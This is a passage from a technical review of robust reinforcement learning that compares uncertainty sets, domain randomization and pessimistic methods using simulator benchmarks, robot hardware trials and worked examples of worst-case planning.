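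Other methods train an adversary without specifying a set of kernels. In RARL, a second network learns to push the robot in ways that reduce its return, and training alternates between the two networks. Chen and colleagues limit the push on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to 5 newtons on the foot. The implied uncertainty set contains all the kernels that pushes of up to 5 newtons can produce. But nobody calculates which changes in gravity or friction the set contains, and an adversary that has found one effective way to push may have missed a more harmful one.

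RAMBO applies the same idea to a learned model of the environment. An adversarial term in the training objective changes the model to make the policy's predicted results worse, while a second term keeps the model close to the recorded data. The balance between the two terms determines how far the model can move, so there is no radius for an engineer to inspect. In Chen and colleagues' published settings for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the adversarial term has a weight of zero, so training has no worst-case element.

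A method called ATLA trains an adversary that alters what the policy observes and leaves the physics alone. Domain randomization has no adversary.

| Method | What training varies | Explicit set of kernels? |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Next-state distribution in each value update | Yes, a total variation ball |
| DR-SAC | Next-state distribution in each value update | Yes, a KL ball |
| RARL | Force on the robot | Only implied by the force limit |
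| RAMBO | Learned model of the dynamics | Only implied by the fit to data |
| ATLA | The policy's observations | No |
| Domain randomization | Simulator parameters, drawn at random | A range of parameters, but training averages over it |

Even RFQI and DR-SAC do not produce a certificate, because their networks only estimate the worst-case value, and training does not prevent them from overestimating it.

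### What 220 shifts in simulators show

The main experiment in RobustRLlib compares 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard, under 220 perturbation configurations. The tasks cover walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Half of the configurations test methods that learn offline, and half test those that learn online by interacting with a simulator. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. On the walking tasks, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

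They grouped the configurations into four levels of severity. In the walking tasks, for example, the mildest level changes gravity by 10 per cent and the strongest by 40 per cent. Both robust and standard methods scored lower as the shifts grew. Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every level, but their advantage fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest.

The size of this advantage depends on the comparison. A robust method can beat the average standard method simply because it builds on a good learning algorithm. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with the particular algorithm that each one extends, where the benchmark included it:

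| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard method | Methods with a matched base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
| Online, altered learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
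| Offline, generative model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

The offline methods with generative models have the largest advantage over the average standard method, but most of it comes from their base algorithm, and the interval for their gain over that algorithm includes zero. Online methods show clearer gains. Some of these gains may come from longer training, since ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm they extend trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments also had it.

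RFQI is missing from the matched comparison because the benchmark has no non-robust version of it. RFQI is the only method in the main experiment that sets a radius around the nominal transitions, so there is no clean estimate of how much that radius contributes.

Under changes in dynamics, the strongest online results came from methods that alter the training environment, such as domain-randomized SAC. The strongest offline results came from methods with generative models, such as FWM, which trains on futures sampled from a learned model. Neither domain-randomized SAC nor FWM computes a worst case. Domain randomization also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of change as the tests. In the walking tasks, both training and tests varied gravity, body shape and motor gearing. Training varied them by up to 10 per cent. The mildest tests used values at the edge of that range, and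 the strongest used values four times as far from nominal.

### Protection that does not match its label

Engineers would like to match the method to the problem they expect, for instance by choosing one built for noisy sensors if they are worried about sensors. Chen and colleagues tested this on Hopper with 22 configurations for online methods and the same 22 for offline methods, 44 in total. Each configuration changed one part of the interaction between the agent and its environment, such as the observations, actions, dynamics or timing.

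A method's stated purpose was a poor guide to which shifts it would handle well. ATLA-SA, designed for corrupted observations, led the online methods on both observation and action shifts. Domain-randomized SAC varied only physical parameters in training, yet it led on delayed execution as well as on dynamics. Among offline methods, different methods led on different kinds of shift. All 44 configurations use the same simulated robot, so the rankings may not hold for other machines. They still show that a developer cannot rely on a method's description and has to test it on the shifts that matter.

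The remaining nine of the benchmark's 273 configurations combine several shifts. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues borrowed disturbances from a project on humanoid robots: changed friction and mass, weaker or stronger motors, sudden pushes, noisy torque and delays of one or two control steps. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, they changed mass, damping and motor strength, added sensor noise and irregular timing, and moved the goal. They tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which smooths its policy around recorded states.

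Under the combined shifts, both methods fell below half of their nominal score and did worse than under any single shift. Of the single shifts, the change in dynamics caused the largest loss on both tasks. Delay came next for Hopper and lowered its score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that acts late falls over. Displacing the goal lowered the arm's score by about a quarter. Deployment often changes several things at once. A robot in a new building may meet a different floor, a heavier load and a slower network connection, and tests of one shift at a time will then overstate how well it copes.

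Shifts also differ in how much they harm larger models. Chen and colleagues took $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two robot arms fitting a battery into a computer mouse. In simulation, the policy kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur. The size of a disturbance gave little indication of its harm. The blur altered the images by just 13 per cent on their measure, while a change in brightness about seven times as large had almost no effect.

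The score measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not whether they fit the battery. $\pi_{0.5}$ also had no robust training, so the test does not show whether such training would have helped. It does show that an uncertainty set over dynamics can cover the wrong part of the system. A set that covers every plausible value of gravity would have protected this policy from a shift that barely affected it.

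### Explicit sets in deep reinforcement learning

DR-SAC and a recent method for already trained agents give more direct evidence about explicit uncertainty sets. Cui and colleagues report that, under common perturbations on five continuous control tasks, DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary SAC. A ratio this large can occur when ordinary SAC has nearly failed, even if DR-SAC also does poorly. For example, if two agents would each earn 1,000 without the shift but earn 98 and 10 with it, the ratio is still 9.8. The result suggests that a KL ball can prevent some collapses, but it does not show the typical gain.

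*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds an uncertainty set after training. The agent has already learned a policy, a value function and a model of its environment, and its networks stay unchanged. Before each action, the agent uses the model to simulate several sequences of actions. At every simulated step, the algorithm moves the predicted next state a limited distance in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. The agent then chooses the action that does best under these unfavourable predictions.

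The limit on the distance defines an optimal transport uncertainty set, a kind introduced by Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues. Training doesn't use the limit, so engineers can choose it later. A company could set a low limit for a robot in a familiar warehouse and a higher one when the same robot moves to a building site. The method needs extra computation before every action, which matters for a machine that has to react within milliseconds.

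Herremans and colleagues tested the method on Hopper and on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using five training seeds and 20 episodes for each policy. They changed mass, friction, damping or motor gearing, alone or in pairs, and the modified agents lost less performance than the original ones in every test. They also ran a version that plans ahead without the unfavourable predictions. In many cases this version gave no benefit, so the gain in those cases came from the unfavourable predictions. In Reacher, however, ordinary planning accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

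Two other experiments show how the method can fail. A learned model is unreliable in situations unlike its training data, and pessimistic planning tends to lead the simulation into them. The algorithm therefore trains several models and stops a simulation when their predictions differ too much. Without that safeguard, the Reacher agent did worse than it would have without the method. In Hopper with a changed torso mass, uncertainty sets with radii from 0.045 to 0.075 gave stable improvements, but performance dropped at 0.12. As in exact robust planning, a set that is too large makes the policy worse, and here the researchers could find the useful range only by trying several values.

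The method has no formal guarantee. It scores the last simulated state with the original value function, which does not account for anything going wrong afterwards. The calculation matches a single robust Bellman update only when the agent looks one step ahead, although longer simulations gave better results in Hopper.

### Keeping within a cost budget

A real robot can earn a high return while straining its joints or hitting obstacles, so return alone doesn't show whether it is safe. In a constrained problem, domain randomization requires the average cost over the simulated environments to stay within the budget, but a policy can meet this requirement and still exceed the budget in some of them. For example, if $q$ is uniformly distributed over [0.007, 0.093], the crossing has an average cost of 0.05 and meets the budget of 0.06, but it exceeds the budget on 38 per cent of the simulated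 floors.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, modify domain randomization to deal with this problem. Their starting point is a bound on the expected cost in the real environment:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]\;+\;\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{model error}\big]$$

$\xi$ is the simulator's randomized settings, and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under those settings. The model error is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L$ bounds how much the expected future cost can change between two states a unit distance apart. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ can be large because an error at one step can affect many later ones. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is 99.

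Engineers cannot measure the model error without data from the real machine, so at each step SPiDR instead runs several simulators with different settings from the same state and measures how much their predictions vary. It multiplies this variance by a number $\lambda$ and adds the result to the cost as a penalty. The penalty is small when all the simulators predict that a foot will land in nearly the same place, but large when some predict a firm step and others a slide, so the policy learns to avoid steps with such uncertain outcomes.

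As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the error term, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included will also meet it in reality. The engineer therefore has to choose $\lambda$, just as a robust planner has to choose a radius. The variance measures only disagreement among the simulators, so the penalty stays small wherever they all make the same mistake. SPiDR has no inner minimum over kernels, so its results support pessimism in general more than robust MDPs in particular.

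RobustRLlib includes SPiDR in a simulated drawer-opening test with a robot arm. Each of 14 conditions moved one physical property or delay outside its training range, and the budget limited how much the arm could strain its joints in an episode. Chen and colleagues used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. SPiDR and domain randomization were both built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and each opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes and domain-randomized PPO in none.

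This is strong evidence that success at a task is a poor predictor of its cost. It is weaker evidence for SPiDR's penalty, because the published settings train SPiDR-PPO with a cost budget but domain-randomized PPO without one, so the latter had no incentive to spare its joints. A fair test of the penalty would give both methods the same budget.

As and colleagues ran hardware trials on a small remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained each policy entirely in simulation, then tested it five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Domain randomization met the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both. The result on the Go1 was the same when the researchers replaced SAC with PPO, so it did not depend on one learning algorithm.

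The extra caution did little to reduce performance. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and the real robot. On the car, SPiDR performed better, because the car trained with domain randomization drove fast and often overshot the target. As and colleagues also tried RAMU, a risk-averse method that gives more weight to bad transitions. With RAMU, the Go1 followed the commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without a fall. However, they used RAMU's default settings, and it might have done better with tuning.

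Simulated tests suggest why the choice of method mattered on hardware. SPiDR and RAMU did about equally well on tasks from a standard benchmark with altered physical parameters, but only SPiDR met the budget in a race-car task where the test simulator included physical effects that the training simulator lacked. Real machines are more like the race-car task, since they rarely differ from a simulator only in the values of its existing parameters.

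### What went wrong on the water

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a controller to steer a small, twin-hulled autonomous boat over floating waste and catch it in a net between the hulls. They used PPO with domain randomization and no uncertainty set. Training varied the sensor noise, the centre of mass, external forces and the strength of the thrusters, which could differ by up to 10 per cent.

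The researchers then ran the same tests in a second simulator and on the water. Each of 14 conditions had 15 targets at distances of 3 to 9 metres, for 210 simulated trials and 210 matching field trials. A trial counted as a success if the vessel passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. To keep camera errors out of the comparison, the researchers used a program that imitated the camera to supply the target positions in both settings.

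In 23 of the 28 sets of 15 trials, the controller succeeded every time. It also handled several disturbances that went beyond its training. When the researchers cut the right thruster's power by 30 per cent, it still reached every target on the water, and with a 50 per cent cut it missed only one. An off-centre load of 5.2 kilograms, about 15 per cent of the vessel's mass, caused no failures, although training had not varied the mass. The load did increase energy use, as measured by the commands to the thrusters, by about a quarter.

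Four of the five imperfect sets had the same cause. The vessel's control unit limits how fast a thruster command can change, so a switch from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The researchers discovered this limit by measuring the signals the unit sent to the motors. To see how much it mattered, they trained a second policy in the same way, but without the limit in its simulator.

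| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Limit included in training | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Limit included, position data 100 ms late | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Limit omitted from training | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Limit omitted, position data 100 ms late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Under the policy trained without the limit, the vessel swung from side to side because commands took effect too late. On the water, its unnecessary turning rose from about 10 degrees per approach to more than 120, and its energy use nearly doubled. A delay in the position data worsened performance only when the simulator lacked the correct limit.

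Domain randomization did not compensate for the missing limit, because none of the randomized quantities resembled it. An uncertainty set built from the same quantities would also have left out the limit. Measuring the control unit and correcting the simulator helped more than any added randomness could have. The second simulator, which included the limit, revealed the problem before the vessel went into the water, although the policy missed more often in the water than in that simulator.

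In later trials, the vessel used its real camera to search for plastic bottles and collected 35 of 40 without help. Wind had pushed the other five outside the search area. A more robust steering controller would not have fixed this, because the program that chose the next target did not account for drift.

The boat and race car studies used different measures, which may explain why they seem to support different conclusions about domain randomization. Batista and colleagues counted whether the vessel reached its target, and domain randomization did well once the simulator was accurate. As and colleagues checked whether agents stayed within a cost budget, and domain randomization failed on both machines. Task performance and safety also differed within their Go1 results, where domain randomization kept most of its reward but broke the constraint.

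### Do explicit sets beat domain randomization?

None of these studies makes a controlled hardware comparison between an explicit uncertainty set and domain randomization. In the two hardware studies, As and colleagues compared domain randomization with a penalized version of itself, and Batista and colleagues had no robustly trained policy to compare it with. The RAMU test on the Go1 comes closest, but it used default settings, and RAMU gives extra weight to bad outcomes instead of minimizing over a stated set. Cui and colleagues and Herremans and colleagues used explicit sets, but on benchmark tasks rather than physical robots.

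The simulator results don't settle the question either. In RobustRLlib, RFQI learns offline from a fixed record, while domain randomization learns online and can generate as much experience as its training budget allows. A difference between their scores would therefore reflect both the uncertainty set and access to a simulator. RARL also learns online, but it trained against pushes, while the tests changed gravity, body shape and motor gearing, which domain randomization had trained on.

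A fair comparison would train one policy to maximize the average return over a range of simulator parameters and another to maximize the worst return over that range, with the same simulator and the same amount of training. Researchers would then run both policies on a machine whose differences from the simulator they had already measured, and report safety as well as return.

Until someone does this, domain randomization is the reasonable default for maintaining performance under known physical changes. It is simple, handled changes in dynamics best among the online methods in the largest benchmark, and worked on the water. The case for adding pessimism is stronger when a machine has to stay within a cost budget, because averaging failed to ensure this on real robots.

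The number of trials needed makes this question hard to settle in practice. Five, ten or 15 runs can reveal a large difference, such as between a robot that falls most of the time and one that never falls, but they are too few to distinguish two policies that both rarely fail. To distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 2 per cent, with a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 600 trials of each policy. On a physical robot, that would mean about 40 failures across the two policies.

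## How much performance does worst-case planning give up?

Robust planning protects the agent in bad conditions but gives up return when conditions turn out to be normal. Suppose again that $q$ could lie anywhere in [0.007, 0.093], so the robust planner takes the detour for a certain 5. If $q$ is really 0.05, the crossing is worth 7, and the detour gives up 2. If $q$ is really 0.093, the crossing is worth 4.4, and the detour gains 0.6. Someone who weighed these cases by their likelihood might choose the crossing, but the worst-case objective ignores likelihood within the set.

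Anyone who chooses a worst-case objective accepts that loss of performance in exchange for protection. Two other problems can reduce performance without adding protection. The uncertainty set may contain kernels that could never occur, and rectangularity may let the adversary combine conditions that cannot hold together. Both make the worst-case value lower than it should be. Performance suffers when the low value changes the agent's choice of action or leads people not to deploy a good policy.

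### Kernels that could never occur

In one common uncertainty set, called a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$, and with probability $R$ an adversary can move the agent to any state. Hwang and Hong (2023) object in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this set includes impossible jumps. A gust can push a drone to a nearby position, but not across the map in one step.

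If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the robust Bellman equation for this kind of set is

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]+\gamma R\min_{s'\in N(s)}v(s')$$

where $N(s)$ contains the states to which the adversary can move the agent from $s$. If $N(s)$ always contains every state, the last term is the same number everywhere and cannot affect which action is best. The planner then chooses the same actions as an ordinary planner with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, that factor is about 0.89, which shortens the planner's effective horizon from about 100 steps to nine. The agent becomes short-sighted, which is a different thing from being careful.

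Hwang and Hong restrict $N(s)$ to the states that the nominal model can reach from $s$ in one step under some action. The last term then varies with the state. The next gust could blow a drone into a power line only if the drone is already close to it, so the planner has a reason to keep away from the line. In their experiments, agents trained with this set earned more reward than standard agents and earlier robust agents when the test environment differed from the training environment.

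Like a KL ball, this set excludes any move impossible in the nominal model, such as the drone being blown 20 metres into the power line. The set is still rectangular, so the worst gust can come from the north at one position and from the south at the next.

### One wind, two segments

Suppose the robot's route has two segments and the same wind blows over both. The wind pushes the robot towards the edge on one segment and away from it on the other. A single number $w$, between −0.04 and 0.04, describes the wind, and the fall probabilities are $0.05+w$ and $0.05-w$. The chance of a fall somewhere on the route is

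$$1-(0.95-w)(0.95+w)=0.0975+w^2$$

which is at most 0.0991, or about 9.9 per cent. Strong wind makes little difference because the extra danger on one segment nearly cancels the reduced danger on the other.

A rectangular set lets the fall probability on each segment vary separately. Each can reach 0.09, so the adversary sets both to 0.09 and the chance of a fall becomes $1-0.91^2$, or about 17.2 per cent. No value of $w$ produces that combination. With a reward of 10 for success and −50 for a fall, the route's worst-case value is about 4.1 with the real wind and −0.3 with the rectangular adversary.

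If a safe alternative is worth 2, the rectangular planner takes it. The route would have been better by at least 2 in every possible wind, so the robot gives up performance without avoiding any real danger. The planner chooses wrongly even though −0.3 is a valid lower bound on the route's value.

The gap widens on longer routes. With ten segments that alternate in the same way, the true worst-case chance of a fall is about 41 per cent, but under a rectangular adversary it is 61 per cent.

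Rectangularity can add caution even when no physical cause links the states. Suppose engineers estimate ten fall probabilities from separate experiments, and each true probability has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its estimated upper limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten exceed their limits is about one in ten trillion. The rectangular worst case still sets all ten to their limits, although some of the estimates would be too high and others too low.

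### Making the adversary commit

When the linked risks belong to different actions in the same state, an $s$-rectangular uncertainty set is a partial remedy. Ou and Bi explain that with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, nature (the adversary in the worst-case problem) in effect sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, whereas with an $s$-rectangular set it must choose them first, which generally leads to less cautious policies.

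In a hypothetical crossing with two lanes, the wind makes the fall probability $0.05+w$ in the left lane and $0.05-w$ in the right. An adversary that sees the robot's lane can make the fall probability 0.09 in either one. Each lane then has a worst-case value of 4.6, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 5. If the adversary must choose the wind before seeing the lane, the robot can pick a lane by tossing a coin. Its fall probability is then 0.05 in any wind, and the crossing is worth 7.

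The drawback of this approach is that the resulting policy acts at random. Grand-Clément points out that this can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. The approach also doesn't help with the two-segment route, because the segments are different states.

Another approach limits how often the adversary may act. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the transition probabilities can depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state and then uses dynamic programming as usual. With $k=1$, the adversary can raise the fall probability to 0.09 on only one segment. The chance of a fall is then 13.6 per cent and the route is worth 1.9, slightly less than the alternative, so the robot still takes the alternative.

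This model assumes that the agent knows how many departures have occurred, but as Grand-Clément notes, an agent that sees only the sequence of states usually cannot tell. The model also fits the wind badly. A real wind changes both segments, so a limit of one departure excludes the real kernel.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, address the links between states more directly. They assume that a few common factors determine all the transition probabilities:

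$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and the adversary chooses it from a set. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are fixed and nonnegative, and they add up to 1. When the adversary changes one factor, it changes the probabilities in every state where that factor has weight.

Any uncertainty set can be written in this form with one factor per state-action pair, so the form alone does not make planning easier. Goyal and Grand-Clement also assume that the factors vary independently. A planner can then find the worst version of each factor, choose the best action in each state, and repeat until the values converge. They prove that this takes polynomial time and that an optimal policy need not randomize.

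They tested the method on two small problems. In one, an owner decides when to repair a machine that deteriorates through eight states. In the other, a doctor chooses between no drug, a low dose and a high dose for a patient who may recover, worsen or die. They extracted the factors numerically from the nominal model, 12 for the machine and eight for the patient, without requiring any factor to correspond to a physical cause.

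The table compares the resulting policies with robust policies for an $s$-rectangular set when each probability can change by up to 0.09. The ordinary policy scores 100 under the nominal model. The last column gives the average score over 10,000 kernels in which every probability varied at random within that limit.

| Problem and set | Score under nominal model | Worst case of robust policy | Worst case of ordinary policy | Average over random kernels |
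|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| Machine, $s$-rectangular | 97.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 95.8 |
| Patient, factor | 92.9 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 73.8 |
| Patient, $s$-rectangular | 89.6 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 64.9 |

For the machine, the factor policy gave the same repair schedule as the ordinary policy. The $s$-rectangular policy did 2.2 points worse than the ordinary policy under the nominal model and 1.2 points better in its worst case. It also did worse on average over the random kernels.

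The patient results are more mixed. The factor policy did better than the $s$-rectangular policy under the nominal model and on average over the random kernels, but it gave up 7.1 points to gain only 0.9 in its worst case, while the $s$-rectangular policy gave up 10.4 to gain 7.2. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case could reasonably prefer the $s$-rectangular policy, although the two worst cases are taken over different uncertainty sets and are not directly comparable.

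Grand-Clément's later lecture notes weaken the case for using factor models to avoid the drawbacks of rectangularity. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in both test problems, a set with independent factors gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set that contains it. Because the weights cannot be negative, making a factor worse for the agent never improves any state's value. The adversary can therefore make every factor as bad as possible at once, which gives every state its own worst distribution.

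The wind is the opposite case, because what harms the robot on one segment helps it on the other. Any set with independent factors that covers all the possible winds therefore still gives at least a 17.2 per cent chance of a fall. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the approach to problems where only some states share factors. Grand-Clément concludes that such sets are equivalent to ordinary rectangular ones for evaluating policies, and that using the rectangular ones directly may be easier.

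The better scores in the experiments must then come from the distributions that each set allows in individual states. In the machine problem, the factor set lets the probabilities for one action change by a total of about 3.2 times the limit on a single probability, compared with about 4.5 times for the $s$-rectangular set. Goyal and Grand-Clement's results therefore support smaller and better-shaped sets, but they are not evidence that linking the states made the policy less cautious.

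### Using records of whole runs

A policy-conditioned set instead limits the statistics of complete runs under a known policy, such as how often robots have fallen on the whole route. Suppose records of the current policy show that the chance of a fall on the two-segment route is at most 12 per cent. The adversary can no longer set both fall probabilities to 0.09, because the chance of a fall on the route would then be 17.2 per cent. The route's worst-case value rises to $10-60\times0.12=2.8$, so the robot takes the route.

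The engineers did not need to know that wind was the cause, because the records reflect the link between the segments. But the records limit only what can happen under the policy that produced them. They help much less with a new policy that crosses at a different speed or enters rooms the old one avoided. The records may also come from a calm season. Because the limit applies to the two segments jointly, the planner can no longer find the worst case one state at a time.

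### Why planners can't simply use the true set

One solution is to give the planner the real set, with one wind for both segments. But evaluating even a single policy over a general set is NP-hard, and finding the best policy is generally at least as hard.

This limit is less severe when a system has only a few shared causes. Engineers can evaluate a policy on the windy route by trying 20 values of $w$ and taking the worst result. Three shared parameters with 20 values each require 8,000 evaluations, which a computer can do for a small model, but ten parameters require about ten trillion.

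When there are few parameters, engineers can therefore generate several candidate policies, some with a rectangular set and some with an ordinary planner, and then compute each one's worst case over the real set. This would show that the windy route is worth at least 4.1 and the alternative only 2. The guarantee holds as long as the calculation doesn't miss a bad value between the points tested. The best policy may still not be among the candidates.

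### Weighting bad models more heavily

Instead of changing the set, a planner can use a less conservative objective than the worst case. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with RAMU, the method that As and colleagues later tried on the Go1. RAMU starts from a probability distribution over models, as domain randomization does, but gives more weight to models that would be worse for the agent.

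The algorithm collects data in one training environment. For each recorded transition, it creates five altered versions in which each coordinate of the state changes by up to 20 per cent more or less than it really did. It estimates the value of each altered next state, sorts the five estimates and takes a weighted average. In the main experiments, the weights come from the function

$$g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big)$$

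where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The $i$-th worst estimate has weight $g(i/5)-g((i-1)/5)$. The worst of the five therefore gets about 46 per cent of the weight and the best about 6 per cent. RAMU does the same with estimated costs, giving the most weight to the highest.

Suppose the five sampled fall probabilities for the original crossing are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. The average value of crossing is 7, the worst is 4.6, and the RAMU value is about 5.9. With RAMU the robot crosses, whereas a worst-case planner with the same five models would take the detour.

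Queeney and Benosman prove that the objective in their method, RAMU, is equivalent to a robust objective in which an adversary changes the probabilities of the models, within limits, separately for each state and action. The guarantee therefore covers the worst allowed reweighting of the models but not the worst individual model. RAMU also needs a distribution over models, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

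RAMU has its own form of rectangularity because the adversary reweights the models separately for each state and action. If both segments of the windy route use the same five fall probabilities, the chance of a fall under RAMU is about 13 per cent and the value of the route is about 2.0, roughly halfway between the rectangular worst case of −0.3 and the true worst case of 4.1.

Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU with other methods on five simulated control tasks, each with a cost budget. They trained every policy with five random seeds and tested it in environments with altered physical parameters. The adversarial method trained the agent against a network that took over the agent's actions 5 per cent of the time to increase costs.

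| Method | Share of tests within the cost budget | Average reward relative to standard safe training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 |
| Domain randomization, same parameters as tests | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, different parameters | 55% | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 |

RAMU earned more reward than standard safe training and stayed within the budget more often, so its pessimism did not lower average reward in these shifted environments. An agent that stumbles loses reward as well as breaking the constraint, so caution can improve both reward and safety. The comparison with equal weights shows that most of the safety gain came from varying the model at all, and the extra weight on bad outcomes added six percentage points. The difference between RAMU and adversarial training is too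 small to rank them with five seeds. These averages also do not show how much reward each method would give up if deployment matched training exactly, which is when the loss from pessimism is most visible.

### When caution is dangerous

So far, the cautious option has been safe, but in many real problems it has risks that the model leaves out. If a self-driving car's uncertainty set lets each nearby driver swerve towards the car independently, every way forward can have a bad worst case in dense traffic. The car may then stop, which looks safe only if the model leaves out vehicles approaching from behind.

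Worst-case planning can also lead to bad medical decisions. Suppose that 10 per cent of untreated patients die, according to years of records, and that a new treatment reduces this to an estimated 6 per cent. Few patients have had the treatment, so the true death rate with it could be anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent. A worst-case planner that takes the untreated rate as exactly 10 per cent will withhold the treatment, because 12 is more than 10. If the estimates are right, that decision leads to four extra deaths for every hundred patients.

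The planner applied worst-case assumptions only to the treatment. If the new hospital's patients are sicker than those in the records, the untreated death rate could be 13 per cent, and the same calculation would then favour treatment. Designers should give the fallback action its own uncertainty set, especially when the fallback is to do nothing. Where inaction causes harm, they should also check how much performance the policy gives up under the nominal model.

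Caution is worthwhile when the fallback is safe and the bad case is both plausible and severe. The crossing is worth 7 if the floor is normal and 1 if it is wet and $q=0.15$. The detour is worth 5 either way, so it is better on average only if the chance of a wet floor exceeds one in three. If the danger is instead spilled oil, with $q=0.5$, the crossing is worth −20, and the detour is better on average once the chance of oil exceeds about 7.4 per cent. If a fall could kill someone, even a small chance of oil would be a good reason to take the detour.

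A cautious policy can also prevent people from learning that the caution is unnecessary. In the Hoeffding example, the robust planner needed data from about 1,660 crossings before it would choose to cross. A robot that always takes the detour records none, so its engineers have to arrange supervised trials or let it keep taking the detour.

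## What happens when the deployed dynamics fall outside the set?

When the deployed dynamics fall outside the uncertainty set, a robust policy's return can fall below its certified return. The size of the possible shortfall depends on how far outside the set the dynamics lie and on the agent's time horizon.

### How far the return can fall

Suppose every reward depends only on the current state and action and lies between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P$ be a kernel in the set. For every state and action, let the deployed kernel $P^{\circ}$ be within $L_1$ distance $e$ of $P$, where $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a fixed policy $\pi$, write $v$ and $v^{\circ}$ for the values under the two kernels, and $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when $\pi$ chooses the action. Subtracting one Bellman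 equation from the other gives

$$v(s)-v^{\circ}(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P_\pi-P^{\circ}_\pi\big)(s'\mid s)\,v(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\circ}_\pi(s'\mid s)\,\big(v(s')-v^{\circ}(s')\big)$$

An $L_1$ distance of $e$ means that $e/2$ of the probability has moved to other next states. No two values differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the first sum is at most $e/(2(1-\gamma))$. The second is at most $\Delta$, the largest gap between $v$ and $v^{\circ}$ in any state. Hence $\Delta\le\gamma e/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

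$$R(\pi,P^{\circ})\ \ge\ \min_{P'\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P')\;-\;\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.02$, the last term is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound is almost useless. The loss from errors in the dynamics grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

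Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that it lets another $e/2$ of the probability go wrong at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e/2)^t$, which leads to a smaller maximum loss:

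$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}$$

The table compares the two bounds at $\gamma=0.99$.

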